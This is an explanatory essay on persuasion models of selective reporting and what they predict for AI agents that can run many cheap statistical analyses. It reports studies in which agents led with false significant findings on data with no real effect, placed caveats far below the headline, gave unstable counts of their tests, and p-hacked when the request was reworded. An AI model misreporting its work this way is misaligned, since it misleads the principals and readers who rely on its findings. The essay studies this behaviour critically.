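# Selective reporting when experiments cost almost nothing: what persuasion models predict for AI agents

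## What do selective-reporting models assume, and where does the cost of a trial enter?

Selective reporting means running several tests of a claim and showing only some of the results, which requires no false statement. Since about 1980, economists have modelled it as a game between a party that wants a claim accepted and a party that decides whether to accept it. The first party is usually a salesman, lobbyist, drug company or researcher. The models matter more now because AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, can run many kinds of test very cheaply. According to *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), producing one more version of a statistical analysis takes seconds, where it used to take hours.

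Suppose a company wants to show that an annual subscription offer lowers the cost of winning a customer. An AI agent analyzes the company's data in 200 different ways, such as by dropping some customers, adding control variables, or changing the measure of cost. Five of these variants show a statistically significant saving, meaning a result that would turn up no more than 5% of the time if the offer had no effect. The agent reports only those five, describes each accurately, and attaches code that reproduces the results. But if the offer had no effect and the variants were independent, chance alone would have produced about ten significant savings. Five out of 200 is therefore evidence against the offer, though the five look like strong evidence for it to a reader who doesn't know about the other 195.

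### The game

In these models, a *sender* tests a claim and reports to a *receiver*. At the start, neither knows whether the claim is true, and both give it the same prior probability, π, of being true. The sender wants the claim accepted whether or not it is true. The receiver reads the report and accepts the claim only if it is likely enough to be true.

How probable a claim must be before an editor should publish it depends on how bad it is to publish a false one. Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* considers a journal editor who gains 1 from publishing a true claim, loses ℓ from publishing a false one and gets 0 from rejecting. If the editor thinks the claim is true with probability q, the expected payoff from publishing is q − ℓ(1 − q), so the editor should publish when q is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ). This threshold is 0.5 if the loss from a false publication equals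 the gain from a true one, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain.

A *trial* is one run that comes out favourable or unfavourable, such as an experiment, a regression, a prompt variant, or a simulation with a new random seed. Its *false-positive rate*, α, is the chance of a favourable result when the claim is false, and its *power*, β, is the chance of a favourable result when the claim is true. A trial is informative because β is larger than α. The sender gains U if the receiver accepts, and pays c for each trial.

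*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) makes this a model of selective reporting by letting the sender conceal a result but not alter or invent one. The sender also cannot prove that a particular trial never took place. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, writes that the sender "can hide but not forge outcomes".

Ruling out forgery is a fairly good approximation for work done by AI agents, even though fraud exists, because omission is much harder to catch. A reader can rerun the code that comes with a reported analysis but has nothing to run for an unreported one. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* points out that AI-assisted analysis leaves no record of earlier attempts unless the analyst deliberately builds one.

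The assumption that the sender wants acceptance regardless of the truth is easier to dispute. A drug company might well prefer not to sell a drug it has come to think is dangerous. Herresthal models a sender like this, who needs less evidence than the receiver to favor acceptance. She finds conditions under which secrecy leaves both better off, because a company that must publish everything may stop testing early for fear of a mildly bad result. Most of these models study a sender who wants acceptance regardless of the truth, which is the harder case for the receiver.

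### When every result is public

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a sender can persuade a receiver without hiding anything. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must by law report the full outcome to a judge. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The *public-experiment benchmark* is this setup, in which the sender (the prosecutor) commits to one test and the receiver (the judge) sees the result whatever it is.

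With no test at all, the receiver always rejects. A perfect test would win acceptance 30% of the time, whenever the claim is true. The sender can do better with a test that is flawed in the right direction. It should always pass a true claim, since failing one throws away an acceptance. It should also pass false claims as often as the receiver will tolerate. If a false claim passes with probability x, the receiver's belief after a pass is

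$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x},$$

which stays at or above 0.5 as long as x is no more than 3/7. At x = 3/7 the test passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. So the receiver accepts 60% of the time while knowing that only 30% of such claims are true, and knowing too that the sender designed the test to get this result.

No test can get the receiver to accept more than 60% of the time. The receiver accepts only when its belief is at least 0.5, and its beliefs must average out to the prior of 0.3, so they can reach 0.5 at most 60% of the time. The receiver gains nothing from a test that reaches this limit. It accepts every true claim and rejects four in seven false ones, which makes it right 70% of the time, the same as if it had rejected everything.

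All of this depends on an assumption that Kamenica and Gentzkow state openly: once the result exists, the sender cannot distort or conceal it.

### When a failed trial can disappear

The sender could instead run the same test in private, rerun it once if it fails, and report whichever run passed. A true claim still passes every time. A false claim fails both runs with probability (4/7)², or 16/49, so the sender has a passing result to report with probability 33/49, about 67%, up from 43% with one run.

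The receiver sees one pass, exactly as before. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, use the term *naive belief* for what the receiver would think if the sender had disclosed everything. Here the naive belief is still 0.5, and a naive receiver accepts. The *selection-corrected belief* allows for the run that may have vanished:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 33/49} \approx 0.39.$$

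That is below the threshold, so a receiver who understands the situation rejects every claim, true or false, and the sender's chance of acceptance drops from 60% to zero. Secrecy has hurt the sender, which would be better off if it could promise to run the test only once. But nobody could check that it had kept the promise.

The same correction works for any number of trials. Suppose the receiver requires k favourable results (the *standard of evidence*) and the sender runs n trials in all (the *search size*). A naive receiver multiplies the odds on the claim by β/α for each favourable result. But what the receiver has really learned is that the sender found at least k favourable results among n attempts. Write A₁ for the probability of that event when the claim is true and A₀ for its probability when the claim is false. Sekeres gives the corrected belief as

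$$\frac{\pi A_1}{\pi A_1 + (1-\pi)A_0}.$$

We can apply this formula to the subscription offer, with a prior of 0.3, a false-positive rate of 5%, power of 80% and, for now, independent variants. A receiver who takes five favourable results at face value multiplies the odds that the offer works by 16⁵, or about a million. Correcting for a search of 200 variants raises the receiver's belief only from 0.3 to about 0.306, because a worthless offer would yield five or more favourable variants 97% of the time.

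Persuasion can survive hidden trials, depending largely on whether the first trial is public. Dai and colleagues study a sender who commits to one public test and may then run more tests in private. In the prosecutor's case, the private tests do no harm. A public pass already wins the conviction, and a public failure proves innocence because the test never fails a guilty defendant, so later results can't help the prosecutor. The prosecutor can still reach a 60% conviction rate. Private tests become a problem again when the receiver has a middle option, such as placing a small order instead of a large one. A sender who has secured the small order has a reason to keep testing privately for a better result, and a receiver who is unsure how far that search could go has a reason to doubt what it sees.

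### Why silence does not give the sender away

When the receiver knows what evidence the sender holds, assuming the worst about anything missing is a complete defence against selective reporting. Suppose every seller has one quality score and can either show it or keep quiet. Buyers treat silent sellers as the average of the silent group, so the best seller in that group gains by showing its score. This lowers the average of those who remain, so the next best seller shows its score too, and the process continues until only the worst seller stays silent. Economists call this *unravelling*.

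Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier. In Milgrom's game, a salesman holds N pieces of data and may withhold any of them but may not misreport. He can always disclose the data exactly, so in equilibrium (where each side does the best it can given what the other does) he never leaves the buyer with a worse impression than exact disclosure would. But the buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if the salesman left too good an impression with some data, he would have to leave too bad an impression with other data, which he never does. Every impression is therefore accurate, and the salesman in effect reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

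The result still holds when the buyer can take in only k of the N items. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k best items and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a reader of the subscription report who knew that the agent had run 200 variants could infer from the five reported successes that the other 195 had failed.

These results assume that the receiver knows N, the number of trials. Milgrom notes that the buyer can therefore verify, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests treating N as a random number that nobody can verify but does not analyse that case, the one that describes an AI agent's private search. Five favourable results could be all of five trials or the best of 200, and an honest sender who ran only five cannot prove it. Assuming the worst does not help the receiver, because without a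 limit on the number of trials the receiver can always imagine more failures.

Later models show how much depends on this knowledge. Dai and colleagues note that if the receiver knows the maximum number of trials the sender could have run, the sender can run that many, including uninformative ones if necessary, and show them all. The receiver then knows that nothing is missing. Unravelling also works in a 2009 model by Henry, which Felgenhauer and Schulte discuss, because the sender fixes the amount of research in advance and the receiver can work out how much was worth doing. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's own model, the sender decides after each result whether to continue, so the receiver can work out the plan but not how many trials it required this time. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), a disclosed experiment can also change the receiver's view of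 how many experiments there were, and so of what the sender may be hiding.

### The stakes-to-cost ratio

A receiver who cannot count the trials can still work out how many would have been worth running for the sender, and that number depends on the cost of a trial. Felgenhauer and Schulte assume a prior of one half and a trial that gives the right answer with the same probability in both states. Suppose that this probability is 7/8, as in their examples, and that one favourable result is enough for acceptance.

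The first trial comes out favourable half the time, so it is worth U/2 to the sender, who will run it only if U is at least 2c. If it fails, the sender's own belief in the claim falls to 1/8, and the chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 7/32. A second trial is then worth running only if U/c is at least 32/7, or about 4.6. Below that level, the sender stops after one trial, so the receiver can take a favourable result at face value and believe the claim with probability 0.875. A little above it, the sender will run a second trial if the first fails, and a favourable result justifies a belief of only 0.81. Once U/c reaches 8, the sender keeps running trials until one succeeds, because even a sender certain that the claim is false expects to spend only 8c to get a favourable result. The receiver therefore learns nothing from that result, and its belief stays at one half.

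Only the ratio U/c matters in this calculation, so halving the cost of a trial weakens the evidence as much as doubling the prize. Identical evidence can therefore deserve different degrees of belief depending on who presents it. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's example, a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a large firm with the same evidence because the firm had more reason to keep searching. The receiver can respond by raising k, the number of favourable results it requires, but how well this works as c falls is a separate question.

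### What "cheap" can mean

People who say AI has made testing nearly free may mean any of three situations, which the models treat very differently.

*The cost is small but positive.* The costs of repeated failures add up, and the sender may at some point decide that the claim is not worth pursuing. This happens more often when the claim is false. A success is therefore still some evidence for the claim, provided that the standard of evidence is high enough that the sender might give up before meeting it. An agent's search normally falls into this case, since every run uses some computing time.

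*The cost is exactly zero and the number of trials is unlimited.* The sender has no reason to stop, and because any trial can err, the sender will eventually meet any fixed standard the receiver sets. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that persuasion is then impossible. The sender could learn the truth almost for certain but would have no way to convince the receiver of it.

*The cost is zero but the number of trials has a limit.* In Herresthal's model the sender can run at most T free tests, a cap that represents limited resources. Sekeres's model has a fixed list of M reasonable analyses, and as c falls, the search size rises towards M and stops there. The cap then replaces U/c as the guide to the number of trials. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent trials, a false claim has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of producing at least five favourable results in ten trials, but a 97% chance in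 200. Free trials are therefore fairly harmless when the list is short and the receiver knows its length. If the list grows as testing gets cheaper, as Sekeres warns it may, the cap no longer protects the receiver.

### Fresh data and re-analysis

So far, "trial" has covered two different activities. A sender can draw fresh data by recruiting new participants, taking another sample or rerunning a simulation with a new seed. It can also reanalyse the same data with different choices, as the agent did with the subscription offer. Felgenhauer and Schulte's trials behave like fresh draws. The chance error in each trial is independent of the others, so a sender who runs enough of them finds out whether the claim is true.

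Re-analyses of the same data tend to give correlated results. If the customers who got the offer happened to be easy to win anyway, many variants will show a saving together, and two regressions that differ by one control variable are close to being the same trial. In the extreme case where all 200 variants always agree, a worthless offer yields 200 favourable results 5% of the time and none otherwise. The 97% figure is therefore too high for the agent's search, though nobody can tell by how much without knowing how the variants correlate. Sekeres, whose formulas assume independence, calls that assumption a failing and suggests counting the effectively independent tests instead. Because of this correlation, five re-analyses that agree support a claim much less than five separate studies that agree.

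Re-analysis also makes the search hard to count. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of an agent that studies a minimum-wage increase and could report its effect on teenagers or on adults. It looks at the data, sees a larger response among teenagers and reports the test for teenagers. That test would have been valid if someone had chosen it beforehand. It is no longer valid, because the same data both picked the question and answered it. The agent need not have meant to search for anything, and it may have run only one formal test, so a log of completed regressions would show n = 1. (Asked for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, four leading agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.)

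The two kinds of trial also differ in how much time and money they take. An agent can run another regression in seconds, and simulating another sample may take little more. Recruiting another thousand customers for a real experiment still takes money and weeks, however good the agent is at analysing the data.

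## How cheap have trials become for AI agents, and do the agents select?

A working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres (2026) reports that an AI agent needed 14 minutes for a basic reproduction of a published economics analysis, while the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project of 41 papers took 40 hours. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb's online summary of the working paper, gives the ratio as about 1 to 172 and notes that it rests on a single timing.

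The 172-fold saving could be too high or too low. It may be too high because human replication teams usually do more than reproduce a number. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, cite an average of 13 active days for reproducing an article and checking its robustness. But a typical team is much slower than the fastest one, so the saving for a typical team may well be larger than 172-fold.

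In the models, c is the cost of one *more* trial, which neither timing quite measures. Most of the work in reproducing an analysis is setting it up. Once the code works, changing a control variable and rerunning it takes far less. Gunsilius and colleagues found that their agents took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. At that extreme, an agent that works for an hour produces code that runs in about a fortieth of a second. So an extra trial takes almost no time if the agent loops over a list of variants, but noticeably longer if it starts afresh and reconsiders the whole analysis.

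### Prices per analysis

Several groups have published what their agent experiments cost. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test, then had each agent revise its work twice. This cost $1,558, or roughly $10 per agent, and took about 25 hours. The human study they copied used 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work. Gao and Xiao then built a cheaper procedure for published papers, in which agents list the defensible ways to run an analysis and estimate all of them. It cost tens of dollars per paper and produced 1,755 estimates for ten papers, an average of less than a dollar per estimate.

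Experiments that use AI models as subjects are cheaper still. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, says that running one more configuration takes "seconds and pennies". She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The versions differed in, for example, the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A sender could have reported any of these results and described the method accurately.

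Machine-learning experiments that need their own computing cost more. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises research papers by running new experiments in response to AI reviewers. Each paper took about nine hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost about $65. This is very low by historical standards, but the developers still tested only 30 papers, mainly because of their budget. They could not afford the $6,500 that 100 papers would have cost.

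Automated research used to require more human work. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested an early system for writing research papers automatically. Computing cost only $6 per manuscript, but each manuscript also took about three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. Agents have since taken over much of that work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 correctly completed 93.4% of the reproduction tasks from 54 papers, and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex completed 62.1%. Newer agents rarely make serious errors on a well-defined task. When Gunsilius and colleagues had stronger AI models review nearly 3,000 analyses by GPT-6-Luna, a current OpenAI model, the reviewers passed at least 98.5% of them. A reader can therefore no longer count on catching a cherry-picked analysis by finding a mistake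 in it.

### What has stayed expensive

Agents have not made data easy to get. Access to data limited Gao and Xiao's finance study far more than the labour of analysis did. They set out to re-estimate the main claims of 620 papers but had to drop 228 because the data were restricted, hand-collected or otherwise unavailable to them. The agents ran 62,409 specifications for the 324 papers in the final sample.

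New data from people also remain expensive, and Vaccaro notes that this limits how many versions of a human experiment a researcher can try. A clinical trial has to enrol patients and wait for their outcomes. Laboratory work uses materials and equipment, and having an agent write the protocol does not make cells grow faster. A full training run of a frontier AI model occupies a large computing cluster for weeks, so a developer cannot do 200 runs and report the best five.

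But one expensive trial can make thousands of cheap ones possible. A drug company that pays for a single clinical trial can have an agent analyse the results by age group, outcome and follow-up date. An AI developer that trains one model can test it with many prompts and on many benchmarks. In the models' terms, the sender's c is high for fresh data and very low for re-analysis. A reader who sees only that the data were expensive may wrongly conclude that the search was short.

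### Who does the selecting?

In persuasion models, a single sender fills roles that are separate when someone delegates the work to an AI agent. The *principal*, the person or organisation that sets the task, has the stake in the outcome. The instruction specifies what sort of result the agent should bring back, and may or may not reflect that stake. The agent may also tend to favour striking results, whoever is asking. Any one of these can produce a selective report without the other two, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, removing the principal's incentive does not stop an agent from cherry-picking by habit.

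In a survey from early 2026 that Gunsilius and colleagues cite, 39% of economists who do quantitative work said they regularly used coding agents.

### A job programme with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues ran the most informative test so far of what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any of the outcomes measured. The trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and half of the participants were assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months.

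The prompt said that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It invited the agent to explore the data by comparing outcomes, follow-up dates and groups of participants, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding. This is a fairly ordinary request, with some pressure to find something and reminders to be honest about it.

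A single test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna led its report with a significant finding in 98% of runs, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. An agent that tested each outcome once at each date would run 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant 60% of the time. Luna, Sol and Sonnet exceeded that rate, which they could do by also testing subgroups and alternative specifications.

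Luna's chosen tests were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new datasets with no effects, between 4.1% and 5.9% came out significant, about the rate expected by chance. The excess significant results came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. To measure this selection directly, the researchers reran Luna on random subsamples of its original data. It chose its original analysis again in about 10% of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in only 0.3% of the others.

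Some peculiarity of the simulated data might have caused this behaviour, so the researchers also used data from three published economics experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and consumer ethics. They replaced the real treatments with random labels that could have had no effect. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of those runs.

They then gave the simulated programme a real effect, raising employment after a year by 6.2 percentage points. Luna now reported a significant finding every time, compared with 98% of the time when there was no effect. In 12 of 99 runs, it picked an outcome that the programme had not changed. Someone who gives the programme a 0.3 chance of working in this way, and learns only that Luna found something significant, should raise that chance to about 0.304. A reader may learn more from the particular outcome and the size of the estimate.

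### Disclosed on page three

These agents behaved somewhat differently from the sender in the models, who conceals unfavourable trials. Most reported that they had run many tests, and many worked out that their finding would not survive a correction for the number of tests. They tended to put this information far below the headline. The table covers the same simulated data, and its last three columns include only the reports that led with a significant finding.

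| Agent | Led with a significant finding | Median number of tests stated | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Opening admitted that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% | 54% |

Someone who read only the opening of each report would meet a false finding with no concrete reason to doubt it in 83% of all runs for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. Each figure is the share of runs that led with a significant finding multiplied by the share of those reports whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt. The agents differ more on this measure than in how often they led with a significant finding. Sonnet often led with a false positive but immediately said that it was probably false.

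A reader who finished the report would usually learn that the search had been large. Whether a trial counts as hidden therefore depends on how far the receiver reads and whether the principal passes on the whole report or only its first paragraph. A principal who wants the claim accepted can delete the caveats from the agent's report without any statistical skill.

Even the number of tests an agent reports is an unreliable guide to the size of its search. In a separate exercise on minimum wages, Sol reported running 26 specifications. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect and ran Sol another 200 times with the same prompt, it reported between 12 and 1,252. An agent may search longer on some datasets than on others, so the count from one run doesn't show how many specifications it would have tried if the results had been different.

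### When the prompt asks for the best result

That separate exercise used data from a famous 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. They compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data on 410 restaurants and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses the agents could justify. They requested selection much more openly here than in their prompt about the job programme.

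Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by about three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect). Its method was close to one of Card and Krueger's. In reruns on random subsamples, Luna chose this analysis 12.6% of the time when its result was at least as significant as in the original run, and 7.2% of the time otherwise. Two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-Terra and GPT-6.1-Sol, showed a similar or slightly larger preference.

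The pattern was clearest in the agents' individual decisions about how to measure employment and whether to adjust for restaurant chain. Luna picked each of the main options 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result. But it still used its preferred measure of employment, which counts part-time workers fractionally and leaves out managers, in 39% of the cases where another measure would have given a stronger result. Luna seems to have a sensible default that it sometimes abandons for a better p-value.

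Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not that analysis looked favourable. In 97% of the reruns it openly declined to lead with the most compelling result. After looking at the full data about 30 times, it explained that picking the smallest p-value "would overstate the evidence". Sonnet sometimes recognised the data as Card and Krueger's and might have known from that which analysis to run, so the researchers disguised the variable names and the setting. Sonnet still showed no significant selection.

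Yet the same model led with a false positive in 74% of runs on the job programme. Sonnet resisted when the prompt asked outright for the most significant result, but mostly went along when the prompt asked for something compelling and defensible. The wording of the prompt may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ in several ways.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) had found a similar split in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*. To p-hack is to try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They gave the two coding agents data from published studies that had found little or no effect. The agents refused plain requests to produce a significant result, sometimes calling them misconduct. When the prompt instead described the task as responsible reporting of uncertainty and asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates, the agents searched many specifications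 and returned the largest effects.

These results suggest that training has taught some agents to recognise a request for p-hacking but has been less successful at teaching them to avoid the practice. A principal who knows this can get an agent to p-hack by politely asking for a strong finding, without lying to it.

### Do agents take the client's side?

Selection is more worrying if the agent works out which answer its principal wants and looks for it. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) studied this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* by giving many AI analysts the same data and hypothesis. An AI reviewer screened out unsound analyses, but the rest still reached very different conclusions. The disagreement came from identifiable choices of method, as Gao and Xiao also describe. Changing the *persona* in the prompt (the character or outlook the analyst was told to adopt) shifted the conclusions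 even among the analyses that passed review.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found the same thing when they asked agents a politically charged question, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave some agents an anti-immigration persona and others a pro-immigration one. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got similar results. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found that immigration significantly reduced support, while 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found that it significantly increased support.

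With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect disappeared. No agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction, and the two camps' average results were almost the same. This was only one question and one dataset, so it doesn't show that newer agents can't be steered. But we can no longer assume that results about personas from early 2026 apply to current models.

Luna still favored some results over others, though. In a further test on the same survey data, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked it to lead with "the most compelling finding" for a policy discussion. The agent tried six measures of support for welfare, and all six fell as immigration rose. It reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", the opposite of what the client would have hoped for. In reruns on subsets of countries, it chose this analysis in 15.8% of the cases where the analysis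 looked at least as significant as before, and in 6.4% of the others. The choice didn't depend much on the client. Luna led with this analysis in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration think tank and 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration one.

After six unwelcome results, the sender in the models would have kept looking for a welcome one or said nothing. Luna instead stopped after six and gave its client the strongest result it had, welcome or not. It seemed to prefer any finding to none, largely regardless of which way the finding pointed. That tendency produces false positives, but it doesn't systematically favour the client.

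Some systems also select when they are simply asked to do good research. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, tested two open-source systems that carry out research projects from start to finish, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Both showed signs of choosing easier benchmarks and of selecting results after the fact. This may be partly because the models learn from published literature, which is full of selected results.

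### Principals who select for themselves

Even if an agent were unbiased, the principal could still cherry-pick among its runs. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately exclude this by fixing the prompt before the agent sees the data. Their figures therefore measure only the agent's selection, and a principal who rewrites the prompt after a disappointing answer adds another round of search to the agent's own.

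The 150 agents in the stock-market study show how much room a principal has to select results. When testing whether the market had become more efficient, agents that used one common measure found a positive or negative trend depending on whether they took its absolute value, and both versions appear in the existing literature. For trading volume, the choice between counting shares and counting dollars accounted for 95% of the variation between agents. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet also consistently favored different measures. A principal who wanted a particular answer could run both models several times, at about $10 per agent, and keep the report that best supported it. Each agent would have done honest work and could truthfully report that it had not selected anything.

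AI companies have also reported selectively on their own products. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks AI models using votes from people who compare two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. Each trial used fresh data in the form of new human votes, but volunteers supplied them. The relevant cost in the persuasion models is the sender's, which can be low because somebody else bears the cost of the trial.

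Private testing of this kind has a legitimate purpose, because a company needs to find out which version is best. A receiver could correct for the search if the company disclosed how many variants it had tried. It is less clear what disclosure would achieve in the case described in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025). Novy-Marx and Velikov searched more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns and kept the 96 that passed a demanding series of tests. A language model then wrote three complete papers about each predictor, 288 in all, each giving a different theory of why the predictor should work. Humans designed the search and ordinary code ran it, and AI added the theories afterwards. Developing a theory used to take a researcher weeks, and readers often treat one as separate evidence that a result is more than luck.

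In 2025 the language model mostly wrote text around results from a fixed program. The agents in Gao and Xiao's 2026 finance study rebuilt datasets, reproduced estimates and chose the alternative specifications themselves. They worked on readers' behalf, checking claims that human researchers had already published. On average, only 25% of the defensible specifications supported the published claim, by the fairly lenient standard of having the right sign and a p-value below 0.10. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in the data, and a true effect can easily fail some reasonable tests. But the specifications closest to the published one were the most likely to support the claim. Among the results that the agents reproduced, the published specification supported the claim in 81% of cases, and the average share of supporting specifications fell to 47% once the agents changed three or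 more choices.

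## Does cherry-picking grow without bound as trials get cheaper?

The answer depends on how we measure cherry-picking. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the number of trials can grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the stakes-to-cost ratio, U/c. But a rational sender never plans to spend more than the prize is worth, and its best result improves very slowly as it runs more trials. The number of false claims that succeed depends mostly on whether the receiver can raise its standard of evidence in step with U/c. False claims almost never meet the standard if it can, but otherwise persuasion breaks down.

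### Deciding whether to run another trial

The sender in this model starts out believing the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and decides after each hidden trial whether to run another. Each trial gives the right answer with probability p, and the sender needs k favourable results.

The sender's belief depends only on the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones. If p is 0.8, each favourable result multiplies the odds on the claim by four and each unfavourable one divides them by four. A sender that starts with two unfavourable results thinks the claim has a 1 in 17 chance of being true and the next trial has about a 24% chance of being favourable. The sender continues if the chance of eventually winning the prize justifies the cost still to come, regardless of how much it has already spent.

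Suppose p is 0.8 and the prize is worth ten trials (U/c = 10). The table shows the results of the sender's best plan under different standards of evidence.

| Standard of evidence (k) | True claims that meet it | False claims that meet it | Belief after k favourable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 36% | 73% |
| 4 | 79% | 10% | 89% |
| 5 | 77% | 4% | 95% |
| 6 | 76% | 2% | 98% |
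| 7 or more | The sender runs no trials | | |

When the claim is false, each favourable result takes five trials on average. A sender who must show two favourable results therefore expects to run ten trials, which costs no more than the prize is worth, so it never has a reason to give up. Because the sender always reaches the standard, the receiver learns nothing from the two results. A receiver who took them at face value would believe the claim with probability 0.94.

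A standard of three favourable results changes the sender's behaviour. Reaching it for a false claim would take 15 trials on average, so a sender whose first two trials both fail gives up. If either succeeds, the sender needs at most two more favourable results and continues until it has them. At least one of the first two trials succeeds 96% of the time for a true claim and 36% of the time for a false one, so a receiver who sees three favourable results believes the claim is true with probability 0.96/(0.96 + 0.36), or 0.73.

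When a sender reports a success, the receiver learns that the sender did not give up before getting one. The success is informative only if senders sometimes quit, because senders with false claims quit more often.

### How high the standard must be

The same reasoning gives a general lower bound. When the claim is false, k favourable results take k/(1 − p) trials on average. If this costs no more than U, the sender never gives up. So k favourable results carry no information when

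$$k \le \frac{(1-p)U}{c}.$$

The receiver also has to leave the sender a reason to start. Suppose the sender plans to continue until it has k favourable results, whatever happens. It will need k/p trials on average if the claim is true and k/(1 − p) if it is false. Since the two cases are equally likely, the overall average is k/(2p(1 − p)) trials. The sender is therefore sure to start searching if

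$$k \le \frac{2p(1-p)U}{c}.$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A sender that can quit does better than one that has to continue, so it may start searching even when the standard is higher. In the table, the formula gives 3.2, but the sender still searches when k is 6.

With p at 0.8 and U/c at 100, the receiver must require more than 20 favourable results, and the sender is sure to search if the standard is 32 or less. If the cost of a trial falls a hundredfold, raising U/c to 10,000, these numbers become 2,000 and 3,200. Gao and Xiao's agents produced estimates for less than a dollar each. At a dollar per trial, the receiver would have to require more than 2,000 independent favourable results for a claim worth $10,000 to the sender.

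Exceeding the minimum does not guarantee persuasion, since the receiver's belief must also reach its threshold for acceptance. When trials are weak, with p close to one half, a failure barely changes the sender's belief, so a sender willing to start has little reason to quit after failures. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that in some such cases, under every standard, the sender either keeps searching until it meets the standard or does not search at all, so no number of favourable results can persuade the receiver.

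### If the standard stays fixed

Real receivers often keep the same standard when testing gets cheaper. A reader may still accept one result significant at the 5% level, as readers did before AI agents. A sender with a false claim then needs 20 independent trials on average, whether each costs a dollar or a cent. Once trials are cheap enough that the sender never gives up, further price drops save the sender money but do not lengthen the search.

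The harm can therefore reach its maximum even when the search is short. Every false claim eventually meets the standard, and because the standard is so low, this takes an average of only 20 trials.

The number of trials keeps growing only if the sender has a reason to run more. The receiver may raise its standard, as a rational receiver would, or the sender may gain more from a stronger result. Suppose that the claimed effect does not exist, and that each extra standard error in the reported result is worth as much to the sender as 100 trials cost. The sender does best to stop at the first result above 1.94 standard errors, which takes about 38 trials on average. If trials become a hundred times cheaper, it stops only above 3.36 standard errors, which takes about 2,600 trials on average. The average reported result rises only from 2.3 to 3.6 standard errors.

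### Spending cannot exceed the prize

Before it starts, a sender can always guarantee itself a payoff of zero by running no trials. Any plan it prefers must therefore have an expected payoff of at least zero:

$$U \times \Pr(\text{acceptance}) - c \times E[n] \ge 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$c \times E[n] \le U \times \Pr(\text{acceptance}) \le U.$$

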